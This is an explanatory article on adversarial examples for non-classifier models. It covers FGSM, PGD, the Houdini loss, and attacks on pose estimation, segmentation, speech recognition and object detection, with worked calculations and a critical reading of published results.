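# Adversarial examples for generative models and structured prediction

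## What changes when the output is not a single label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model produces a wrong output, or one the attacker chose in advance. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network that had correctly labelled a photograph as a panda labelled it a gibbon after a change of 0.007 to each pixel value, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

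Most early research dealt with classifiers like this one, which output a single label from a fixed list. Many systems produce larger outputs, such as a transcript from a speech recogniser, a label for every pixel from a segmentation network, or a picture from an image generator. An attack on a classifier either changes the label or fails, but a transcript can be wrong in one unimportant word, in the one word that matters, or from start to finish. The quantities that attackers can optimise are poor measures of these differences.

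### The optimisation problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the first definition. Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, let $f$ be a classifier and let $l$ be a wrong label of the attacker's choosing. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

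Solving this exactly is hard, so in practice they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss on the label $l$. (A loss is a number that is low when the model's output agrees with a given answer.) Later work mostly turns the problem round. It fixes how large the change may be and asks for the most damaging change within that limit:

$$\tilde{x}=\underset{\tilde{x}:\ \|\tilde{x}-x\|_p\le\epsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \ell(f(\tilde{x}),y).$$

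Here $y$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ is the loss, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed. A budget means little without its norm. In an image of 784 pixels, for example, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 permits an $L_2$ change of up to 2.8. These norms only roughly capture whether a person would notice the change. They work even less well for text, because a small numerical step doesn't turn one word into another, so attackers usually count edits instead.

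The second formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model produces any wrong output. A targeted attack minimises the loss on one chosen output. Either kind is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, and black-box if not.

### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss near $x$ with a straight-line approximation. Each pixel then contributes its own gradient (the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value grows) multiplied by its own change. Under an $L_\infty$ budget the best the attacker can do is move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

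$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)).$$

For a targeted attack the plus becomes a minus and the target replaces $y$.

Suppose a linear classifier has four inputs, all equal to 0.5, with weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 and a bias of −0.6. Its score is 0.4, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 60% for the correct class. To raise the loss, an attacker has to lower the score, so they decrease the inputs with positive weights and increase the others. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the new input is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6), the score is −0.4, and the probability of the correct class is about 40%. Each input changed by only 0.1, but the score fell by 0.8, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

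That sum grows with the number of inputs, while the largest single change stays at $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues used this fact to explain adversarial examples. In an image with thousands of pixels, many tiny changes that all line up with the weights add up to a large one, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. For a linear model like the one above, FGSM finds the most harmful change within the budget. On a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

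Neural networks are only roughly linear, and a single large step can overshoot. Suppose a model has two inputs, the attacker changes them by $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the score is $0.1-d_1+0.2d_2-5d_1d_2$, with the correct class winning as long as the score is positive. At the start the gradient favours raising $d_1$ and lowering $d_2$. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 does exactly that and ends at a score of 0.03, so the attack fails. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and cuts back any change that has left the budget:

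$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(f(x_t),y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the cutting back. With $\alpha=0.05$ it goes as follows.

| Step | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.10 (cut back from 0.15) | 0.05 | −0.015 |
| 4 | 0.10 (cut back from 0.15) | 0.10 | −0.030 |

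The gradient for $d_2$ changes sign after the first step. PGD follows the new gradient and flips the label, whereas FGSM fails with the same perturbation budget.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss. Their evidence came from image classifiers and from cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally train on. It does not cover attacks that follow the gradient of one quantity when the damage is measured by another, as is usually the case with larger outputs.

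### Scores, decoders and generators

Structured prediction means predicting an object with many interdependent parts, such as a sentence, a parse tree or a label map. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, describe such a model as a function $g(x,y)$ that assigns a score to every possible output $y$ for the input $x$, together with a decoder that picks the highest-scoring one:

$$\hat{y}=\underset{y}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ g(x,y).$$

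An ordinary classifier fits this description too, with perhaps a thousand candidates to score. But if each word of a ten-word sentence can take one of 40 grammatical tags, there are about $10^{16}$ possible taggings. The decoder cannot try them all, so it builds good sequences from good partial ones or uses an approximate search. The tags also depend on each other. "Book" is probably a noun after "the" and a verb after "to", so a change that flips one tag can also flip neighbouring tags. Strongly supported neighbours can also keep a tag from flipping.

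Generative models, which produce new data, come in three main kinds, and an attacker can target a different part of each. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder compresses the input into a short vector, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds an output from it. In a variational autoencoder, a common version, the encoder outputs a probability distribution from which the model draws the code. The decoder receives only the code, so an attacker can target the code and ignore the output.

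Language models and most modern translation and captioning systems generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the input and the tokens so far. The log probabilities of the tokens in the text add up to a score for the whole text, so these systems are structured predictors as well. An altered token near the beginning becomes part of the input for every later token.

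A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise, often guided by text or an image. The output depends on the random start as well as the input, and backpropagating through all the steps takes a lot of computation.

### Losing the gradient, and losing the yes or no

FGSM and PGD need a loss with a useful gradient, which most task losses, the measures used to judge structured outputs, do not have. When an attacker changes the input slightly, the scores $g(x,y)$ shift smoothly, but the decoder returns the same output until another output scores higher, then switches to that one. The task loss therefore has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and no gradient at the points where it jumps.

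The usual solution is a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that replaces the task loss. This works well for classification, where theory links the common surrogates to accuracy. Cisse and colleagues say they know of no such guarantee for the surrogates used in structured tasks, including connectionist temporal classification, a standard training loss for speech recognisers. Their proposed Houdini loss has the task loss as one of its factors.

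A small calculation shows how a surrogate can mislead. Suppose a segmentation network has two classes and the attacker maximises cross-entropy summed over pixels. Pushing the correct class of an already wrong pixel from a probability of 1% to 0.01% adds 4.6 to the loss and creates no new error. Pushing another pixel from 55% to 45% adds 0.2 and flips it. An attacker who follows the sum may spend much of the budget on pixels that were lost already. (Dense adversary generation, an attack by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, avoids this by dropping pixels from the sum once they are wrong.)

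An output with many parts can also be partly wrong, and an attacker may intend this. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tried to erase the people from a network's label maps of street scenes without changing the rest of each map. With an $L_\infty$ budget of about 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, they changed the predicted labels of over 85% of the person pixels and preserved those of over 97% of the background. Both figures are necessary because an attack that changed every label in the map would score 100% on the first.

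When a model's output is not a single label, researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. For classifiers, the standard measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that the model mislabels or, in a targeted attack, labels as the attacker wished. For transcripts, success could mean that any word changed or that the whole transcript matched the attacker's sentence exactly, and success rates under such different rules are not comparable.

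Speech recognition has its own measure, the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker said "turn the lights off in the kitchen" and the system wrote "turn the light on in kitchen", there are two substitutions and one deletion in seven words, so the rate is 43%. If the system had changed only "off" to "on", the rate would be 14%, but the command would still have been reversed. A high word error rate shows that an attack was disruptive, but an attack can do harm even when the rate is low.

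The common measure for regions of an image is intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the true region has 100 pixels, the predicted one has 80, and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 50%. Researchers usually average this over classes so that small classes count as much as large ones. Erasing a 2,000-pixel pedestrian from the prediction for a half-million-pixel image barely changes the share of correct pixels, but it reduces the intersection over union for "person" to zero if nobody else is in the picture.

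Generated pictures have no natural threshold for a successful attack. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make an autoencoder rebuild a different picture from the one it received. They found no binary criterion for success, so they plotted the distance between the rebuilt picture and the target against the size of the change to the input, using 100 settings of the trade-off for each of 25 image pairs. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, restored a binary criterion by adding an "oracle" that assigns the generated output to a class. In practice, this can be a classifier that the attacker trains. Using a language model to judge free text relies on the same idea.

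A judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate. Kos and colleagues used a classifier on the latent code to guide an attack, and it was sometimes confident about codes unlike anything in its training data. The decoder reconstructed nothing plausible from those codes. When a judge model is the only measure of success, it seems that people should at least check some of its verdicts.

### Two meanings of transfer

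When Fischer and colleagues write that existing attacks "transfer" to segmentation, they mean that a method carries over: someone takes an algorithm designed for classifiers, swaps in a new loss, and runs it afresh on a new kind of system. More often the word refers to a finished adversarial example. An attacker makes it on a source model and then tries it, unchanged, on a target model. This second kind of transfer is what makes many black-box attacks possible, because the attacker never needs the target's gradients. (Some papers call the source model the "surrogate model", which has nothing to do with a surrogate loss.)

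An attack algorithm may carry over easily to a new task and still produce examples that fool only the network they were made on. Even among classifiers, a high white-box success rate is poor evidence that an attack threatens other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using the iterated form of FGSM with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255. The success rate was 99.6% on ResNet-50, 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% on ViT, a transformer. One-step FGSM had a lower success rate on ResNet-50, 49.2%, but higher rates on VGG-16 (54.6%) and ViT (11.9%). Methods designed for transfer can do much better; one called GRA reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT.

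Adversarial examples may transfer better in one direction than the other. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples from a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate on a similar network with 100 units per layer, while examples from the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate on the larger. Xie and colleagues also tested transfer across tasks, applying finished perturbations between segmentation networks and object detectors.

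### First steps, and the limits of the subject

Several groups began attacking models other than classifiers at about the same time. Tabacof and colleagues published their attack on autoencoders in December 2016. Kos and colleagues published attacks on related models in February 2017, though they say early drafts of their work were public slightly before the other paper. In March 2017, Fischer and colleagues and Xie and colleagues separately published attacks on segmentation models, and Xie and colleagues also attacked object detectors. The same year, Cisse and colleagues used one loss to attack speech recognition, human pose estimation and segmentation. These papers showed that the methods carry over from classifiers, though the networks they tested were small or are now dated.

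This topic covers small changes to the input of a trained model. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training set, and persuasive prompts, which use plain language to get a chatbot to break its rules and have no perturbation budget. A vision-language model, which takes images along with text, could be made to write a forbidden sentence by an imperceptible change to a photograph or by a typed argument, but only the altered photograph is an adversarial example.

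## How the Houdini loss attacks a task's own score

The Houdini loss of Cisse, Adi, Neverova and Keshet includes the task loss, such as a word error rate, as a factor and still gives an attacker a usable gradient. They used it against networks for human pose estimation, segmentation and speech recognition, and compared it in each case with the network's own training loss. Houdini did much better than the training loss on speech, but its advantage on images was smaller and less consistent. It is unclear how much of either gain comes from the task loss.

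### A probability times the task loss

For an input $x$, its correct output $y$ and some other output $\hat{y}$, the loss is

$$\ell_H=\mathbb{P}_{\gamma\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[g(x,y)-g(x,\hat{y})<\gamma\big]\cdot\ell(\hat{y},y).$$

Here $\ell(\hat{y},y)$ is the task loss for returning $\hat{y}$, and $\gamma$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference $\delta=g(x,y)-g(x,\hat{y})$ is the margin by which the correct output's score exceeds that of $\hat{y}$. The probability is close to 0 when the correct output scores much higher, one half when the two scores are equal, and close to 1 when $\hat{y}$ scores much higher.

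Suppose the model is already wrong and $\hat{y}$ is the output that its decoder really returns. Then $\hat{y}$ scores at least as high as $y$, so the margin is zero or negative and the probability is at least one half. It follows that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(\hat{y},y)\ \le\ \ell_H\ \le\ \ell(\hat{y},y).$$

For example, if the task loss is 0.5 and the wrong output leads by 1, the probability is 0.84 and the Houdini loss is 0.42. Cisse and colleagues stress the right-hand inequality, which makes Houdini a lower bound on the task loss. An attacker needs a lower bound because raising it to 0.42 guarantees a task loss of at least 0.42.

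An untargeted attack, however, usually starts from an input that the model gets right, where the guarantee is trivial. The decoder returns $y$ itself, so the task loss $\ell(y,y)$, the Houdini loss and its gradient are all zero. The attacker has to supply a different $\hat{y}$, and Cisse and colleagues suggest the output with the second-highest score. The margin is then positive and the bound no longer holds. If $\hat{y}$ has a task loss of 0.5 and its score trails that of $y$ by 1, the probability is 0.159 and the Houdini loss is about 0.079, but the true task loss is still zero. The bound holds again only if $\hat{y}$ becomes the decoder's output, and a third output may overtake the correct one first.

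Targeted attacks do not have this difficulty. The attacker replaces $y$ with the desired output and minimises the loss. The model's real output differs from the desired one at the start, so it can serve as $\hat{y}$ and both inequalities hold. The left-hand one is useful here because it limits the distance between the output and the target to twice the Houdini loss.

### The gradient

The probability in the formula is the area under the bell curve to the right of $\delta$:

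$$\mathbb{P}[\gamma>\delta]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{\delta}^{\infty}e^{-v^2/2}\,dv.$$

Moving $\delta$ to the right removes a thin slice of this area, and the height of the slice is the height of the curve at $\delta$. The derivative with respect to $\delta$ is therefore $-e^{-\delta^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. For a fixed $\hat{y}$ the task loss is a constant, and the input affects $\delta$ only through the two scores, so the chain rule gives

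$$\nabla_x\ell_H=\frac{e^{-\delta^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\ell(\hat{y},y)\,\big[\nabla_x g(x,\hat{y})-\nabla_x g(x,y)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the model's score for $\hat{y}$ fastest relative to its score for $y$, and ordinary backpropagation computes it. The attacker does not need to differentiate the task loss, so the loss can be any measure, including one that cannot be written as a sum over words or pixels.

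In the example with a task loss of 0.5 and a margin of 1, the number in front of the bracket is 0.242 × 0.5, or about 0.121. At a margin of 5 it is about 0.0000007, and at a margin of about 15 it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Cisse and colleagues expect small margins, for which the exponential is close to 1. But the size of the margin depends on the scale of the score. If $g$ is the log probability of a whole sentence, a correct transcript can easily score 50 or more above an unrelated one.

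### Where the task loss matters

Cisse and colleagues do not discuss one consequence of their gradient, which follows from the formula directly. For a single pair $(y,\hat{y})$, everything in front of the bracket is one positive number. FGSM and PGD keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and multiplying by a positive number changes no signs. The FGSM step is therefore

$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x g(x,\hat{y})-\nabla_x g(x,y)\big),$$

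and the task loss has dropped out. An attacker could double it, or replace the word error rate with the character error rate, and take exactly the same step. The same is true of a normalised step, which divides the gradient by its length. With a plain gradient step the task loss changes the length of the step and not its direction.

The task loss can still influence such an attack in two ways. The attacker can use it to choose $\hat{y}$, for instance by picking the highest-scoring output that counts as an error. Or, if the output has many parts, such as keypoints or pixels, each part can have its own Houdini term. When the attacker adds up these terms, the numbers in front of the brackets act as weights and do change the direction of the sum.

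The weights can matter a good deal. Suppose each part has two possible labels and a task loss of 1 for the wrong one. The table compares each part's weight under Houdini with its weight under cross-entropy, assuming both losses use the same margins.

| State of the part | Margin | Houdini | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, by a wide margin | −4 | 0.0001 | 0.982 |
| Right, nearly tied | 0.2 | 0.391 | 0.450 |
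| Right | 1 | 0.242 | 0.269 |
| Right, by a wide margin | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.018 |

Cross-entropy again puts more weight on the part that is already misclassified, whereas Houdini gives that part almost no weight and concentrates on parts whose predictions are close to flipping. Most of that benefit comes from the bell curve. The task loss helps only where some errors matter more than others, such as when mislabelling a pedestrian pixel is worse than mislabelling a road pixel.

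Cisse and colleagues compared Houdini only with training losses, so their results show the combined effect of its parts. Measuring the task loss's contribution would require comparing Houdini with the plain score difference for the same $\hat{y}$.

### Earlier methods from training

Researchers who train structured predictors had run into the zero-gradient problem years before Houdini, and Joseph Keshet, who co-wrote Houdini, worked on several of their solutions. Training changes the model's weights to lower the task loss, while an attack changes the input to raise it, so some guarantees that are useful for training are not useful for an attack, and vice versa.

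The structured hinge loss, which structured support vector machines use, looks for an output that combines a high score with a high task loss:

$$\ell_{\text{hinge}}=\max_{\hat{y}}\big[\ell(\hat{y},y)+g(x,\hat{y})-g(x,y)\big].$$

The decoder's real output is one of the candidates, and its score is at least that of $y$, so the maximum can never be below the real task loss. The hinge loss is therefore an upper bound on the task loss, which helps in training, where the aim is to lower the task loss, but an attacker can raise the bound without raising the task loss. Even for training, Keshet, in the review chapter on these methods *Optimizing the Measure of Performance*, knows of no guarantee that minimising the hinge loss also minimises the task loss.

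Its gradient, like Houdini's, is a difference between the score gradients of two outputs, but the competing output comes from loss-adjusted decoding, a search that maximises the score plus the task loss. This search is practical when the task loss splits into local pieces that fit the decoder's algorithm, but many task losses don't split this way. Houdini needs only the value of the task loss for one pair of outputs.

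Direct loss minimisation drops the upper bound and estimates the gradient of the task loss itself. In 2010, McAllester, Hazan and Keshet, in *Direct Loss Minimization for Structured Prediction*, proved that this gradient exists once the task loss is averaged over continuous inputs. For a model whose score is a weighted sum of features, $g(x,y)=w^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, and under mild conditions,

$$\nabla_w\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat{y}_w,y)\big]=\lim_{\tau\to 0}\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,\hat{y}_\tau)-\phi(x,\hat{y}_w)\big].$$

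Here $\hat{y}_w$ is the ordinary output and $\hat{y}_\tau$ is the output when the decoder adds $\tau$ times the task loss to each score. For most inputs, a tiny $\tau$ doesn't change the output. It does for inputs near a boundary between two outputs, and the average over those inputs shows which way the task loss is moving.

That average is a problem for an attacker, who has one recording or one photograph and wants a gradient with respect to it. For a single input the task loss is still a step function, so the theorem does not supply the gradient that the attack needs. Cisse and colleagues object to the method on other grounds: it needs two decodings per update, and they call it extremely sensitive to the choice of $\tau$. (One of their NeurIPS reviewers asked for a citation for that last claim.)

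The probit loss is Houdini's closest relative. It adds normal noise $\nu$ to every weight of the model, decodes, and averages the task loss over many draws:

$$\ell_{\text{probit}}=\mathbb{E}_{\nu\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[\ell(\hat{y}_{w+\nu},y)\big].$$

Each noisy copy of the model still jumps between outputs, but the share of copies that make a given error varies smoothly. McAllester and Keshet proved in *Generalization Bounds and Consistency for Latent Structural Probit and Ramp Loss* (2011) that probit loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited training data and suitable regularisation, minimising it leads to the lowest task loss that any linear predictor on the same features can reach. However, Cisse and colleagues estimate that computing a stable gradient takes hundreds to thousands of decodings.

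Houdini replaces the noisy copies with a single formula. McAllester and Keshet show that with two labels and a feature vector of length 1, the probit loss is the probability that a standard normal draw is at least as large as the margin. Houdini gives the same value if $\hat{y}$ is always the wrong label. With more than two outputs, the two losses differ because probit averages over every output a noisy model might return, while Houdini compares only two. Cisse and colleagues write that Houdini shares the desirable properties of probit loss, but the only theoretical support they give is the lower bound, and they do not prove consistency.

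| Loss | Outputs that the gradient compares | Decodings per step | Relation to the task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured hinge | Loss-adjusted and correct | 1 | Upper bound |
| Direct loss minimisation | Loss-adjusted and ordinary | 2 | Gradient of its average, in the limit |
| Probit | Many, from noisy models | Hundreds to thousands | Its average over the noisy models |
| Houdini | $\hat{y}$ and correct | At most 1 | Between half and all of it, if $\hat{y}$ is the real output |

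### Pose estimation and segmentation

A pose estimator locates a person's joints and other keypoints in a photograph. The hourglass network that Cisse and colleagues attacked produces a heatmap for each keypoint, which estimates how likely the keypoint is to be at each pixel, and it predicts the pixel with the highest value. The network is trained on the squared error of the whole heatmap, but it is scored on the percentage of keypoints it places within half a head size of their true positions.

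The attackers set $\hat{y}$ to the highest-scoring location more than half a head size from the correct one. They applied normalised gradient steps to 3,000 validation images from MPII, a standard pose dataset. After 100 steps, the share of correct keypoints fell from 89.4% to 0.57%, compared with 24.12% after 100 steps on the squared error.

Because the steps were normalised, the size of the task loss could not affect their direction for any one keypoint, but the choice of $\hat{y}$ could. An attacker can increase squared error with any distortion of the heatmap, including one that lowers the peak without moving it, whereas the Houdini attack raises $\hat{y}$, the strongest rival that would count as a miss. This seems a likely reason for the faster collapse, and a simpler attack that raised the same rival might work as well.

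The score can also overstate the visible damage. Cisse and colleagues observe in the July 2017 preprint that the predicted poses still looked plausible overall. The network made mistakes typical of pose estimators, such as swapping left and right limbs or joining limbs from different people.

For segmentation, they attacked Dilation10, a convolutional network, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, and used cross-entropy for comparison. They measured the perceptibility of each attack as the root-mean-square change per pixel. The table gives perceptibility at two stages. "Halfway" means 50% correct keypoints for pose and half the original mean intersection over union for segmentation. "End" means convergence or 300 steps. The pose rows come from the preprint because the published paper omits them.

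| Attack | Training loss, halfway | Houdini, halfway | Training loss, end | Houdini, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, targeted | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Segmentation, targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini halved the segmentation score with a change about 30% smaller, and its change was about half as large at the end of the untargeted pose attack. The difference was negligible at the halfway stage of targeted pose attacks, and Houdini had no advantage at the end of targeted segmentation attacks. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims a higher success rate with a less perceptible perturbation "in all cases".

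NeurIPS published two reviews with the paper by Cisse and colleagues, and both reviewers doubted the image results. The first concluded from the pose and segmentation tables that "the two losses perform similarly" and asked how Houdini differed from probit. The second found Houdini clearly better on speech but saw no large difference on images. Both rated the paper just above the threshold for acceptance. The published version added a probit experiment and the exact keypoint percentages after 100 steps.

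Those percentages answer part of the reviewers' criticism. A fall to 0.57% instead of 24.12% is a large difference in speed, but the reviewers were concerned with the size of the perturbation. They were right about the targeted attacks and somewhat harsh about the untargeted ones. The segmentation table also omits the attacks' final scores, so two perturbations of equal size there may have done unequal damage. And the comparison was with plain cross-entropy, not with the attack of Xie and colleagues, which wastes less of the perturbation budget on pixels that are already misclassified.

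Targeted attacks on images did work. Cisse and colleagues made the pose network output the pose of someone lying down for a photograph of someone standing. They also made the segmentation network output the label map of a different street, or the outline of a cartoon character. The pose examples they show took between 435 and 1,000 steps.

In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), Shah, Jain and colleagues tested several pose-estimation architectures on two datasets and found them relatively robust compared with classifiers and segmentation networks, so the near-total collapse of the pose network under Houdini doesn't mean that such systems are unusually fragile. Single-step attacks were surprisingly weak. Networks that produce heatmaps, like the one in the Houdini experiment, were more robust than those that output coordinates directly. Shah and colleagues describe the Houdini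 paper as the closest earlier work but say that it lacks an in-depth analysis of pose systems. In segmentation, Houdini was the first of several specialised losses. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) lists later ones, including cosine similarity and SegPGD.

### Speech recognition

The speech recogniser had two convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers and a final fully connected layer, much like DeepSpeech 2. Its input was spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy is spread over frequency and time, and it was trained with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. This loss adds up the probabilities of all the ways a transcript could line up with the audio, and Cisse and colleagues used the same computation for the score $g$. On unaltered recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English read aloud, the word error rate was 12% and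 the character error rate was 1.5%.

The attack covered all 2,620 recordings in the clean test set, with an $L_\infty$ budget on the spectrogram. The wrong transcript $\hat{y}$ was always "Forty Two", a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Word error, CTC | Word error, Houdini | Character error, CTC | Character error, Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
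| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 12% |

At the smallest budget, the word error rate under the Houdini attack was 2.3 times the rate under the CTC attack. Since 12% of the words were wrong before any attack, Houdini added 34.5 percentage points, more than four times the 8 that CTC added. Houdini at a budget of 0.05 did almost as much damage as CTC at 0.2. Houdini's advantage was much smaller in all the image results.

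The word and character columns are hard to reconcile, though. English words average five to six characters including the space, so a character error rate of 12% means about two wrong characters for every three words. That is too few to make 96% of words wrong, unless many of the errors added or removed spaces, which can each make two words wrong. Comparing losses within a column is probably safer than relying on the absolute figures.

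It is also unclear why the gain was so large. If $g$ is a log probability, "Forty Two" must score so far below the correct transcript of a long sentence that the factor $e^{-\delta^2/2}$ rounds to zero on a computer. If $g$ is an ordinary probability, the margin stays between −1 and 1, so the factor stays well above zero. But the probability of "Forty Two" is then so small that its gradient contributes almost nothing, and the attack mainly lowers the probability of the correct transcript, which the CTC attack already does. Cisse and colleagues report neither the scale of the score nor any rescaling. The second reviewer asked them exactly what they meant by "score", which anyone trying to reproduce the result would need to know.

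Cisse and colleagues ran an ABX test to find out whether people could hear the changes. About 100 listeners heard an original clip and its adversarial version, then heard one of the two again and had to say which it was. At least nine people judged each of 100 pairs. They were right 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and Cisse and colleagues concluded that the difference was not statistically significant. With 900 or more independent judgements, however, guessing would give a result more than about 3.3 points from 50% only one time in twenty, so some listeners may have heard a slight difference. The second reviewer noticed a buzz in the submitted audio files and attributed it to the conversion from spectrogram back to sound. If the original clips went through the same conversion, the buzz may have masked part of the change.

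The figure of 53.73% appears again in the comparison with probit at a budget of 0.05, so the listening test probably used that budget. There is no listening-test evidence for the larger budgets, at which the word error rate approached 100%.

In the probit comparison, Cisse and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the recogniser, which took about 20 times as much computation as Houdini. Probit caused a higher character error rate, 5.97% against Houdini's 4.50%, but listeners could tell every one of its examples from the original. Cisse and colleagues blame the noise in the weights, which seemed to add white noise to the sound. They estimate that a stable probit gradient needs hundreds of copies or more, so 20 may have been too few for a fair test, though using more would have required even more computation.

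Targeted attacks on speech mostly failed. When the target sounded very different from the recording, the transcript was wrong but did not necessarily resemble the target. When the two sounded similar, the transcript moved towards the target without matching it. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the recogniser output "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". Cisse and colleagues give two such examples but no success rate, and conclude that targeted attacks are much harder on speech than on images. The obstacle turned out to be their method, because within about six months Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, could make a similar recogniser output any phrase they chose, and succeeded in every attempt.

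The last experiment tested transfer to a black-box system. Cisse and colleagues made adversarial clips on their own recogniser, played them aloud in front of an Android phone, and recorded the Google Voice application's transcripts. One clip began "Her bearing was graceful and animated". Google Voice got most of the original right, but its transcript of the adversarial version began "Mary was grateful then admitted". Counting the wrong words in the two printed examples gives word error rates of 12% and 20% for the originals, and 65% and 80% for the adversarial versions.

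These clips show that a perturbation made on one recogniser can still disrupt another after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. The paper does not report how many clips the researchers played or how they chose the examples they printed, so it is unclear how often this happens. The researchers also did not play clips with random noise of the same size, which would have shown whether Google Voice was reacting to the adversarial pattern or just to a degraded recording.

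## Attacks on segmentation, detection and other per-pixel predictions

A segmentation network classifies every pixel, so an attacker who wants to ruin its whole output has to change hundreds of thousands of predictions with one perturbation. Changing one input value may push some pixels towards a wrong label and others back towards the right one, and the attacker's loss determines how much each pixel counts. Much of the progress since 2017 has come from changing this weighting.

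### Dense adversary generation

Xie and colleagues treat segmentation and object detection as one problem. In both, a network classifies many targets in a single image: pixels in segmentation, and candidate boxes, called proposals, in detection. Their attack, dense adversary generation (DAG), gives each target $n$ with correct label $l_n$ a wrong label $l'_n$, chosen by shuffling the list of classes once per image. If $f_c(x,n)$ is the network's raw score for class $c$ at target $n$, the attacker lowers

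$$\sum_{n\in\mathcal{T}_m}\big[f_{l_n}(x,n)-f_{l'_n}(x,n)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{T}_m$ contains the targets that the network still classifies correctly at step $m$, including any that have recovered. The attacker scales each step so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, and stops when the set is empty or after 200 steps (150 for detection).

DAG adds up its steps without limiting the total perturbation, but the root-mean-square change was only about 0.003 on a scale of 0 to 1. On 736 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes and a background class, the attack lowered the mean intersection over union (mIoU) of a network built on VGG-16 from 65.49% to 4.09%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the finished perturbations and applied them again, the score was 65.47%, so the damage came from the perturbations' pattern, not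 their size.

Detection is complicated by the fact that the Faster R-CNN detectors in these experiments first propose boxes and then classify them, and a perturbation changes the proposals too. Even if an attacker fools the network on every original box, the detector may propose new ones and classify those correctly. The number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels, so attacking them all is infeasible. Xie and colleagues kept about 3,000 overlapping proposals per image instead of the usual 300, so that most of the plausible new boxes were within a few pixels of one they had attacked. On a VGG-based detector, this attack reduced mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds and correctly labels objects without false alarms, from 69.14% to 5.92%.

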